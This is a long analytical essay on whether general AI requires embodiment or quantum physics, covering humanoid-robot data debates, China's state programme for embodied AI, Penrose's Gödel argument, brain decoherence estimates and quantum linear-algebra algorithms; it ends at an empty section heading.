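Rodney Brooks, who led the Cog project, thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) mainly criticises Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoid robots on video of people at work. He pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and that video records none of what they sense.

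He described a film from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish researcher who studies touch. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. The film shows how much touch helps, but she did light the match. She could still see it and feel forces in the rest of her hand, and, unlike a robot without touch, she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

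Brooks also argues more generally that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture the important parts of each signal. They had spent decades or longer finding ways to store and transmit these signals so that people could understand them elsewhere. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch, so nobody knows which parts of the signal a learning system needs. This is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't prove that robots need human-like touch, because a camera close to the fingers might supply some of the same information. Brooks admits that language models surprised him by succeeding without the grounding in experience that researchers had long expected them to need.

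Generalist comes closest to answering Brooks's objection when its announcements describe how people make the recordings. It says that teleoperation produces slow, clumsy data partly because the operator can't feel the forces on the robot. A person using a wearable device works at natural speed, and a person holding a gripper can feel through it when an object slips or sticks. Touch therefore shapes the movements in the recordings. But if the device does not record the forces, the network has to infer them from images. Generalist's account answers part of the objection, and the rest depends on what the robot can sense when it works.

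Dyna Robotics (2026), a rival company, challenges him more directly. It says that it trained its model DYNA-2 on over a million hours of first-person video of people and that performance kept improving with more data. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue, lists the company's results on 14 tasks after further training with robots. Average success was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the robot always failed with up to 100,000 hours and succeeded 90% of the time with a million.

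Touch should matter for turning a key, so this result would be evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's view if outsiders confirmed it. The average is more favourable to him, because the robots still failed at nearly half of their attempts after a thousandfold increase in video.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) forecasts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". GEN-1 does not refute this, because folding boxes with a pair of robot arms is only a small part of what hands can do, and impressive demonstrations often take years to become products. But "pathetic" is vague enough that Brooks and his critics could disagree in 2036 about whether the same robot had proved him right.

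### Physical skill and general intelligence

Generalist claims that only experience of the physical world will let machines make sense of the knowledge on Wikipedia. The record of language models is already strong evidence that such experience isn't necessary.

The weaker claim is that physical skill is progress towards general intelligence. If AGI is defined to include physical work, as Spiegel defines it, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 are progress, provided their results hold up. On a narrower definition, they are progress only if physical training improves something beyond physical work, and none of Generalist's three announcements reports a test of that. Xiaomi's researchers mixed pictures and text into a tenth of their pretraining data, but only to preserve what the vision-language model already knew.

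So far, skill at handling objects and skill at reasoning look fairly separable. GEN-1 learned to handle objects well with little help from web data, and language models learned to reason well with little or no robot data. Where the abilities overlap, general models may have the advantage. In simulation, Xiaomi's model completed about 14% of attempts on the RoboDojo benchmark, the best result among the robot models in its comparison, while Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly scored 64.9%. The test conditions may have differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it suggests that general reasoning can make up for a lack of physical training on some tasks, and no comparable result shows physical training making up for a lack of general reasoning.

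GEN-1.5's ability to learn from one demonstration is the best argument for robots as a route to general intelligence. Generalist did not train the model for this, and the ability resembles one that appeared in GPT-3 after training on a large amount of text. Working out the goal of a demonstration and finding another way to reach it is part of what people mean by intelligence. However, the resemblance suggests that the ability comes from training a large network to predict varied sequences, whether of words or of movements. In that case, a body is one expensive source of suitable sequences among several.

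Researchers could test this with Generalist's existing robots. They could demonstrate an abstract rule with blocks, such as continuing a pattern of colours or reversing the order of a row, and see whether the model applies it to a new arrangement. If models with more physical pretraining were better at solving such puzzles, and not just at moving the blocks, that would be evidence that models learn something more general from physical work.

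## China's state programme for embodied AI

China's national government and many Chinese cities have backed embodied AI since 2023, and prominent scientists there call it a path to AGI. *China's Embodied AI*, a December 2025 study by Hannas and colleagues, documents this backing. Three of its four authors work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The lead author, William Hannas, was previously the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China.

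The study draws on Chinese policy documents, conference programmes, news reports and public statements by scientists. It also counts research papers with authors in China whose titles or abstracts contain terms such as "embodied intelligence". The number of these papers rose steadily from mid-2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua University published the most, with 43 in nearly four years, which is a small total for a major university. Part of the rise may come from robotics researchers adopting a fashionable term for work they were already doing.

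### From Beijing's measures to the five-year plan

In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI, which listed embodied intelligence, general agents and brain-like intelligence among the "new paths" to explore. That November the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published guidance on humanoid robots, calling for a robot "brain" based on large AI models. The ministry therefore wanted embodied AI to build on large models, as Physical Intelligence does, rather than replace them.

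Support grew quickly in 2025. In February Beijing adopted a plan to develop over 100 key technologies, deploy some 10,000 robots and build an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027. In March Premier Li Qiang's annual report to the legislature listed embodied intelligence among the technologies to be developed for the first time. In April Shanghai published a list of AGI "innovation tasks" that began with computing infrastructure for training robots. In October a plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee named embodied AI, brain-computer interfaces and a few other technologies for faster development under the next five-year plan.

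An October 2024 guide to grading embodied intelligence makes the most direct link between robots and AGI. It covers perception, cognition, decision-making, autonomy and generalisation, and its top grade, G5, is AGI. Hannas and colleagues attribute the guide to China's National Library of Standards, but its formal status is unclear. Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026) describes a later document, on benchmark tests, as the country's first industry standard for embodied AI. Putting AGI at the top of a scale for robots assumes that improving robots eventually leads to AGI. The scale only defines the grades, so publishing it adds no evidence for that assumption.

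The Chinese term for AGI literally means "general-use artificial intelligence". Hannas and colleagues say that Chinese writers use it in the same sense as the English term. But some official uses look more modest. The Beijing municipal standard *家庭环境通用人工智能视觉心智能力测试规范* (北京市市场监督管理局, 2026), in force since September 2026, specifies how to test the visual cognition of "artificial general intelligence" in the home. Presumably a household product can undergo this test without anyone claiming that it is generally intelligent.

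### What the scientists claim

Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua and one of China's best-known AI researchers, argues that human intelligence depends on learning through interaction with the physical world, and that embodied intelligence will therefore push AI towards AGI. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University call the lack of physical interaction in large models "a bottleneck on the path to AGI". Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, said in 2023 that AGI will need embodied entities that interact with the real world.

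Hannas and colleagues conclude that a "chorus" of China's top AI scientists see embodiment as the best and perhaps the only way to AGI. Their quotations support "best" better than "only". Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called embodied intelligence "the only way" to develop AI sustainably, but did not mention AGI. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths to AGI: large models trained on huge amounts of data, embodied models, and brain emulation, which reproduces the workings of a brain in a computer. Wu Zhaohui, a former vice minister of science, also wants China to pursue AGI in several ways. *具身智能发展趋势与展望*, a review by 郑, 杨 and colleagues in a Chinese engineering journal, calls embodied intelligence "one of the key paths" to machines that think and act like people, and gives large language models a key role in speeding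 up its development.

Many of these researchers also use "embodied" more broadly than the word suggests. One of the study's examples is Tong Tong, an experimental AI "child" from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which learns by interacting with a simulated environment. If a simulated body is enough, then AGI could require embodiment without requiring robots, and some of China's spending on factories and motors would be irrelevant to whether it does.

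Researchers outside China also hold this belief. Hannas and colleagues cite a 2023 article in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, with many co-authors, argue that matching the perception and movement of animals is most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. In 1990, Rodney Brooks drew the same conclusion from evolution. But AI has since developed in the opposite order, with language models achieving strong results in mathematics and programming before any machine could move around a kitchen as capably as a cat.

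### Five claimed advantages

Hannas and colleagues list five "theoretical advantages" of embodied AI. One is that embodied systems should hallucinate less (state fewer plausible falsehoods), because they work from sensory input and real constraints. The study cites no evidence for this. Camera input can correct a robot's mistake about whether there is a cup on the table, but not a mistake about the date of a treaty. Robot training could even increase some errors if it causes the model to lose knowledge it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

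Learning among people is supposed to give machines emotional, motivational and social intelligence. Cog's designers had a similar hope, but the robot never learned to converse. Language models, trained mainly on text, already rate the emotional tone of words about as well as people do. Machines might still gain something from social contact, but that contact doesn't require a body.

The study also says that the data available to embodied systems are limited "only" by the size, complexity and variety of the universe, but a robot can learn only from what somebody pays to record. Chinese officials are trying to provide more of these data. According to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main planning agency, says that "data hunger" is holding back the training of embodied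 AI.

Another claimed advantage is a self-reinforcing cycle, in which learning makes a system better at manipulating its environment, which lets it learn more. Again, the study cites no evidence. If such a cycle were strong, each doubling of experience should help more than the last, but in Xiaomi's experiments with recordings of people, later doublings helped less. This is only indirect evidence against the cycle, because the robots were not learning from their own work.

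Finally, networked robots could share what they learn in real time, which Hannas and colleagues say would shorten the path to AGI. Some sharing clearly works, since π0.7 folded shirts on one kind of robot after training on recordings from other kinds. But developers can copy what a language model has learned just as easily, so this advantage comes from software and doesn't require a body. The paper they cite here is about cooperation among embodied agents, not whether sharing brings AGI sooner.

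### AGI or industry

In *Embodied AI*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) describe five things that China hopes to gain from the technology: higher productivity, a way to make up for the shrinking workforce of an ageing country, a stronger military, other countries' dependence on Chinese robots and, lastly, AGI.

Their evidence for the AGI goal comes from a 2024 report by a research institute under the industry ministry and from scholars such as Zhang Bo. The evidence for the economic goal comes from much more senior sources. Since becoming party leader in 2012, Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for merging digital technology with the "real economy", the production of goods and essential services. The Central Committee's October 2025 proposal presented embodied AI as a new driver of economic growth.

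The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, has the same emphasis. Xinhua's *China's five-year blueprint set to fast-track tech adoption on factory floor* (2026) reports that the plan is meant to move technologies from laboratories to factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* finds that, under the plan, AI's main value lies in its application to business and industry.

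Hannas and colleagues reply that China sees no conflict between practical uses and AGI. They suggest that profits from practical uses could fund AGI research, and point to Chinese brain research, where income from medical treatments funds work on advanced AI. Profits from robots could be used the same way. But a government that wanted only useful robots would have taken nearly every step on their timeline, so the timeline is poor evidence of a plan to reach AGI. Chinese policy seems to aim mainly at industry, while AGI is a goal of many scientists and some local programmes.

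China would also have good reasons to favour robots even if they contributed nothing to AGI. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer note that it has a strong manufacturing base, cheap components and many factories where robots could work, but limited access to the advanced chips that the largest models depend on. But it still imports many of the precise force sensors that robots need for delicate work.

Hannas and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much of this research will speed up AGI and how much will only produce more capable robots, "since embodiment per se will not lead automatically to AGI". They credit the point to Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown. Elsewhere in the study, Riesenhuber criticises language models because their words lack grounding in experience, but he doesn't think that adding a body would be enough.

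### How many robots, and what they do

Chinese companies now make most of the world's humanoid robots, but estimates of the number vary widely. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Over 19,000 of them came from China. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 from China in the same six months, or 97% of the world total.

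A third count, by Counterpoint Research, is much closer to IDC's. Companies shipped just over 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). That leaves about 22,000 for the first half. This is consistent with the figures that AgiBot, the largest maker, cites from Counterpoint in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), which give it 9,700 robots and 43.1% of the world market in the first half.

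The industry group may be counting machines that the others leave out. One could be Bumi, a 98-centimetre robot that chats with children and teaches them programming and dance. Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026) reports that Bumi has sold thousands of units online since April.

The industry group says the sector has moved into routine use at scale. Counterpoint is more cautious, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It attributes most of the recent growth to robots that serve or guide the public in theme parks, shops and reception areas. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree, the second-largest maker, sells mainly to people who buy a few robots for research or entertainment. Robots for manufacturing and warehouses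 were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

There are exceptions. Xinhua reports that humanoids from the Beijing company Robotera are at work in more than ten logistics centres, picking up packages from conveyor belts and turning them over. In residential areas of Suzhou, other embodied AI systems look for smoke, illegally parked cars and dumped rubbish.

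These uses matter to the AGI argument because robots can learn only from the experience their jobs provide. A theme park guide mostly walks and talks, so it probably gets little of the varied experience with objects that supporters of embodiment value. Shops look more promising. Galbot, the fourth-largest maker in Counterpoint's text, runs robots in unattended shops and pharmacies and uses data from real transactions to improve its control system. This is close to the self-reinforcing cycle that Hannas and colleagues describe, but the account includes no figures on how much the robots have improved.

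### Collecting data and avoiding a rush

Chinese governments are helping to collect robot data because ordinary work does not yet supply enough. Beijing's state-backed robot centre has assembled RoboMIND, a standardised dataset for many kinds of robot. Shanghai's centre aimed to collect 10 million physical data entries by the end of 2025. In Wuhan, AgiBot, the manufacturer HEC and a local development zone partnered in March 2025 to create what they called the country's largest centre for collecting robot data. In August 2026 the NDRC said it would build a system for collecting high-quality data from real robots and encourage companies to open their workplaces to the robots. 祝 (2026) reports in *国家发改委谈机器人产业* that the agency will also coordinate a network of training grounds for embodied AI.

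Collecting data with real robots is slow. AgiBot's own facility has over 100 human-operated robots. Recording for eight hours every day, 100 of them would need about 20 months to match the 500,000 hours used to train Generalist AI's GEN-1. An hour of robot recordings may be more useful than an hour of recordings of people, because it captures the robot's own movements. More factories and shops should help, but Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer found that developers often struggle to get data from them. Some industry leaders have asked the government for access to data held by its agencies and state-owned companies.

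Officials also worry that too many companies are making similar robots. In November 2025 the NDRC counted more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and warned that a flood of similar products could squeeze out research. In August 2026 it told local governments to avoid blind imitation. Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides* (2026) reports that the Central Committee and the State Council published guidelines on 9 October warning against blind investment and bubbles in new industries generally. The guidelines also call for wider use of AI, including in humanoid robots, so they are meant to control spending without withdrawing support.

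The technology could still succeed despite waste on this scale. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer compare it to electric cars, where competing provinces overinvested and created large overcapacity, but China still ended up with a world-leading industry. The comparison supports optimism about robots as products, but it is weak evidence about AGI, because people already knew that an electric car was possible and what it had to do.

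### What would count as evidence that the route works

China's plans, funds and factories show that it is committed to embodied AI, but they are very weak evidence that embodiment leads to AGI, because they would look much the same if the result were only better robots. The scientists' endorsements are slightly stronger evidence because the scientists know the field. But Hannas and colleagues selected statements about embodiment and did not take a representative sample of Chinese opinion, and official support gives researchers a reason to connect their work to embodiment. Many also have a commercial interest in the field. By 2025, Tsinghua alumni had helped to found 18 embodied AI companies.

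Better evidence would be a published experiment in which robot data improved a model's general reasoning more than other training at the same cost. The programme is well placed to run one. Chinese researchers already have a possible test. In *人类智能启发的通用人工智能发展阶段测试*, 彭, 何 and colleagues (2026) compare the general cognition of AI systems with that of children of different ages, and report that large models are still far behind. A laboratory could use the parts of this test that involve no physical action to compare models trained with and without data from the state-backed centres.

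*The Tong Test*, an earlier proposal, would judge AGI by physical and social interaction in changing environments. A model trained on robots could do better on this test simply because it had practised that kind of interaction. Similarly, a high score on China's new benchmarks for embodied AI would be evidence of progress in robotics, but not of improvement at anything else.

Even a negative result would be useful, because China may be the first country with enough robot data to make one convincing.

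## The argument that minds or superintelligence need quantum physics

Some writers argue that general intelligence needs quantum physics rather than a body. Some of them expect quantum computers to power an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system designs a better one until the process ends in superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human level. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff argue instead that human understanding depends on quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. If Penrose's reasoning were correct, it would apply to the quantum computers that engineers are now building as much as to ordinary ones.

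### From "maybe" to a prediction

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, trace the idea of a quantum-powered intelligence explosion to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who they write linked superintelligence in 1998 to growth in computing power driven by quantum technology. This overstates his view, because *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) mentions quantum computing only in a note about the longer term, after molecular nanotechnology and qualified by "maybe".

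Bostrom based his forecast on the steady improvement of conventional chips. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives a little over 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain. Hans Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, was 10¹⁴. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure, and in 2008 he added that AGI research still seemed to have had no major breakthrough. By Moravec's estimate, then, conventional chips had supplied the computing power of a human brain, but this alone had not been enough to produce AGI.

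Grabowska and Gunia also cite the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who in 2013 listed technologies that would contribute to a "singularity", a period of radical technological change. His list, too, included quantum computing with a "maybe", and he gave the main role to AGI itself. By Grabowska and Gunia's account, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went further in 2018, predicting a singularity that quantum computers would accelerate. His claim is about speed, so it depends on which computations a quantum computer would accelerate.

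### A problem that no computer can solve

Computers face two kinds of limit. Computability concerns whether any step-by-step method can solve a problem, given unlimited time and memory. Complexity concerns how fast the required time or memory grows as the problem gets bigger. The usual standard for computability is the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. It is slow, but it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can.

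Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve some problems. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether this program would ever stop. A general method for solving the halting problem would tell us without running the search.

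Suppose such a method existed as a program, H. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if it runs forever, and runs forever if it stops. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

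This proof also applies to quantum computers, because an ordinary computer can simulate them. The simulation keeps a list of all 2ⁿ amplitudes for n qubits, updates the list at each step, and calculates the probability of each result. For 300 qubits the list would have about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. That makes the simulation impossible in practice, but a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. If a quantum computer could solve the halting problem, a Turing machine could solve it too by simulating the quantum computer, which Turing proved is impossible.

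Several researchers have proposed using quantum effects to achieve hypercomputation, which means solving problems that no Turing machine can solve. One idea is to store unlimited information in a single qubit's amplitudes, which can take infinitely many values, but measuring the qubit would still yield only one bit. Grabowska and Gunia add that, according to modern physics, a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. They cite the mathematician Martin Davis, who found that claims of hypercomputation usually assume something infinite, such as unlimited precision. Their argument depends on current physics, so a new theory could in principle overturn it.

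### A problem that a quantum computer could solve fast

Factoring shows what quantum computers can do. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, such as 3 and 5 for 15. An ordinary computer can factor any number by trying every possible divisor, though a 600-digit number could require up to about 10³⁰⁰ trials. Better classical methods exist, but their running time still grows very quickly with the number of digits. Grabowska and Gunia confuse the limit on what can be computed at all with the limit on what can be computed in a practical time when they write that no machine could factor integers in finite time before Peter Shor published his quantum algorithm in 1994.

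Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, which repeat every four steps. Half of four is two, 2² is 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the two neighbours usually only share a factor with the original number, but a computer can extract that factor quickly.

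For a 600-digit number, the pattern can be so long that no ordinary computer could calculate far enough to see it repeat. A quantum computer puts a huge number of powers into superposition and makes the amplitudes cancel except where they match the length of the pattern. The running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits, so doubling the digits multiplies the work by about eight. No machine can yet do this for a 600-digit number.

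This speedup depends on the repeating pattern. Many problems in planning and scheduling have answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find, and most have no such pattern. Researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that quantum computers cannot solve the hardest of these problems quickly.

Grabowska and Gunia's main argument goes too far. They reason that quantum computers can't contribute to superintelligence through greater computing power because they can't exceed the limits of a Turing machine. But nobody has shown that superintelligence would have to solve uncomputable problems, and a large speedup of the right computations could be enough. Their better point is that quantum computers offer dramatic speedups only in special cases, and nobody has shown that general reasoning is one of them. Whether machine learning is one depends on the algorithm.

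### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's claim is about what can be computed at all, not how fast. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher John Lucas had already used this theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

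In simplified form, Penrose argues as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all the reasoning by which human mathematicians can establish truths.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own statement G.
3. A mathematician who understands how F works can see that G is true, because G is true exactly when F cannot prove it.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish a truth that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.
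5. So no formal system, and no computer program, captures human mathematical understanding.
6. The brain is a physical object, so it must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

The standard objection to step 3 is that the mathematician can see that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent. Without that knowledge, the mathematician can conclude only that "if F is consistent, then G is true", which F can normally prove itself. It is not known whether people reason consistently. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms that Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, had proposed as a basis for arithmetic. A system that captured all human mathematical reasoning would be far more complicated than Frege's, and nobody could confirm its consistency just by looking at it.

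Penrose replies that mathematicians can recognise and correct their mistakes, so the argument should apply to their corrected understanding. But a program can also check and correct its work. And even if corrected human reasoning is consistent, it may follow rules that people can't identify or can't prove consistent. A computer could then reproduce that reasoning, and no mathematician could outdo it in the way step 3 requires.

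Step 6 also makes it hard to use the argument in favour of quantum computers. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, so a quantum computer would lack the ability that Penrose attributes to people. He therefore looks to a theory, not yet discovered, that would combine quantum mechanics with gravity.

### How long quantum states last in the brain

Penrose and Hameroff locate the process in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, the proteins enter superpositions that last until an effect of gravity makes them collapse. They argue that the collapse does something no algorithm could do and contributes to conscious understanding.

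The usual objection is that the brain is too warm and wet. When a quantum system interacts with its surroundings, information about its state leaks out and the superposition quickly disappears, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly this happens. He started with a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting. Firing moves about a million sodium ions across the cell membrane, so in the superposition each of these ions is both inside and outside the cell. One collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal where an ion is. The superposition lasts for about

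τ = 1/(NΛ)

where N is the number of ions and Λ is the number of collisions per ion each second. With N at about 10⁶ and Λ at about 10¹⁴, τ is about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even a neuron that moved only one ion would keep the superposition for only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a "kink", a travelling change in the electrical arrangement of the proteins, in a superposition of two places. He ignored collisions with water and counted only the electrical influence of the nearest ion, which gives

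τ ≈ D²√(mkT)/(Ngq²)

Here D is the width of the microtubule, m is the mass of the ion, T is the temperature, N (about 1,000) is the kink's charge in units of the electron's charge q, and k and g are physical constants. The result is about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech and thought take between a hundredth of a second and a second, at least 100 billion times as long.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. In their theory, the superposition is between different shapes of the same protein, which are much closer together than two positions of a kink. After correcting for this and other differences, they calculated a survival time of 10 to 100 microseconds. They also objected that Tegmark's method fails at low temperatures. In his formula, the survival time τ does grow with the square root of the temperature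 T, which implies that cooling a microtubule would destroy its quantum states faster, although cooling normally preserves them.

The temperature objection is reasonable, but a formula can fail near absolute zero and still be roughly right at body temperature. The correction to the model matters more because it lengthens the quantum state's survival time up to a billionfold, to as much as 100 microseconds. That is longer than the half a microsecond a kink takes to cross a short microtubule, but still a hundred times shorter than the fastest mental processes Tegmark considered. To close that gap, Hagan and colleagues have to rely on further protection, such as ordered water around the microtubules, and no one has shown that this protects quantum states in a living neuron.

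Tegmark also argued that a long-lived quantum state elsewhere in the brain would not make consciousness quantum, because the state would decohere as soon as it influenced the neurons. This is less convincing against quantum computation in the brain, because every quantum computer loses its superposition when someone reads the answer, and the answer is still useful.

Other physicists who take quantum models of the mind seriously also disagree with Penrose and Hameroff. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, concluded that the Penrose-Hameroff theory is incompatible with decoherence, though they thought Tegmark was wrong to reject all quantum models of the brain. Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in a 2000 paper with the same title as Tegmark's, arguing that decoherence plays a constructive part in Stapp's own theory. He also wrote that the quantum effects in his theory are not the ones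 that quantum computers use. So even if Stapp is right that the mind is partly quantum, his theory gives no reason to build AI on a quantum computer.

### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Hameroff has long suspected that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules. In 2024 Michael Wiest and colleagues at Wellesley College tested a prediction of this idea. They gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then had them breathe the anaesthetic isoflurane. They timed how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex, the ability to turn itself upright. After epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations.

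That is a large effect, but the study used few animals and needs replication. It is also evidence about microtubules rather than quantum physics, because the researchers did not measure any quantum state. Microtubules carry materials inside neurons, and stabilising them could, through ordinary chemistry, change how the cells respond to an anaesthetic. A theory in which microtubules contribute to consciousness purely classically predicts the same delay. Losing a reflex is also only an indirect sign of losing consciousness.

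Experiments on isolated proteins test for quantum effects more directly. Also in 2024, Babcock and colleagues reported signs of superradiance in microtubules under ultraviolet light. Superradiance is a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together, faster than they would separately. The result shows that a collective quantum effect can occur in a warm, wet sample, which weakens the general claim that biology is too messy for such effects. But the emission ends within nanoseconds, and the experiment did not show that microtubules compute anything or influence when neurons fire.

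Spiropulu and Neven (2026) draw a much larger conclusion from what they call recent theories and data from quantum neurobiology. They write that if quantum processes give rise to consciousness and free will, then "only Quantum AI" could make it possible to expand human consciousness. Hartmut Neven founded and leads Google's quantum AI laboratory, so he has a stake in the conclusion. The conclusion also depends entirely on the premise about quantum processes, and it concerns consciousness rather than the ability to do intellectual work.

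### What conventional computers can already do

Even proof that neurons use a quantum effect would not show that intelligence requires one. Transistors depend on quantum mechanics, but a chess program would choose the same moves, more slowly, on a computer made of mechanical switches. To establish that intelligence needs the effect, researchers would have to show that it changes how neurons process information and that no classical process could do the same job. Grabowska and Gunia cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that people are no better than ordinary computers at factoring, the kind of task at which a quantum computer should excel. This is weak evidence against a need for quantum effects, since evolution would not have selected for skill at factoring, and it does not address the unknown physics that Penrose proposes.

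The performance of language models is stronger evidence. They run on conventional chips, and a Turing machine with a source of random numbers could carry out every calculation they make. Any intellectual ability they acquire therefore needs neither a quantum computer nor uncomputable physics. Penrose built his case on mathematics, one of the fields where these models have improved most. They remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment, so one could still claim that those tasks require quantum physics, but so far nobody has given a reason to think that its absence explains the weakness.

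No test of ability could show that people do something uncomputable, because a large enough table could store the right answers to any finite list of questions. A defender of Penrose can reply that a machine may give every right answer without understanding any of them. That may be true, but such a machine would still qualify as AGI if AGI is defined as matching people across intellectual tasks.

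## The quantum recommendation algorithm and the classical one that matched it

Machine learning and the mathematics of quantum computers both consist largely of linear algebra, the arithmetic of tables of numbers called matrices. Many researchers therefore hoped that quantum computers would speed up machine learning as much as Shor's algorithm speeds up factoring. In 2016 two computer scientists published what looked like the best example yet, a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known classical method. Two years later Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm whose running time scaled similarly.

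### Solving equations without writing down the answer

The hope grew out of the HHL algorithm, named after its inventors' initials and published in a physics journal in 2009. In *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008) considered N equations with N unknowns, written Ax = b, where A is the matrix of coefficients, b the list of known values and x the list of unknowns. Many statistical methods, such as fitting a line to data, reduce to solving a system like this.

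An ordinary computer needs at least N steps just to write down x. HHL avoids this by storing lists as amplitudes, so that a billion numbers fit in 30 qubits. The algorithm splits b into components along the eigenvectors of A, which are lists that A only multiplies by a fixed number, called the eigenvalue. Solving the equations then means dividing each component by its eigenvalue. This division sometimes fails, so the computer measures an extra qubit to check and starts again if it did. A successful run leaves qubits whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x.

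Leaving out constants and slower-growing terms, the running time is

T ≈ log(N) · s² · κ² / ε

where s is the largest number of nonzero coefficients in any row of A, κ (the condition number) is the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and ε is the error in the output. For suitable matrices, a standard classical method takes about N · s · √κ · log(1/ε) steps.

Suppose there are a billion equations, with s = 10, κ = 100 and an error of 1%. The quantum formula gives about 3 billion steps and the classical one about 460 billion. The quantum computer needs about 150 times fewer steps, even though N is over 30 million times as large as log N. If κ is 1,000, the advantage shrinks to a factor of about five. Later quantum algorithms are faster. For example, *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) gives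 one whose running time grows with a power of log(1/ε) instead of with 1/ε.

Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature Physics* as *Read the fine print* (2015), lists four conditions for an exponential speed-up. First, the computer must load b quickly. Second, it must quickly carry out a quantum operation based on A, which usually requires that A has few nonzero entries per row and that the computer can look them up in superposition. Third, κ must be small. Fourth, the user must be satisfied with a summary of x, such as the positions of any very large entries, because finding the value of a particular entry generally takes about N runs.

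### What loading costs

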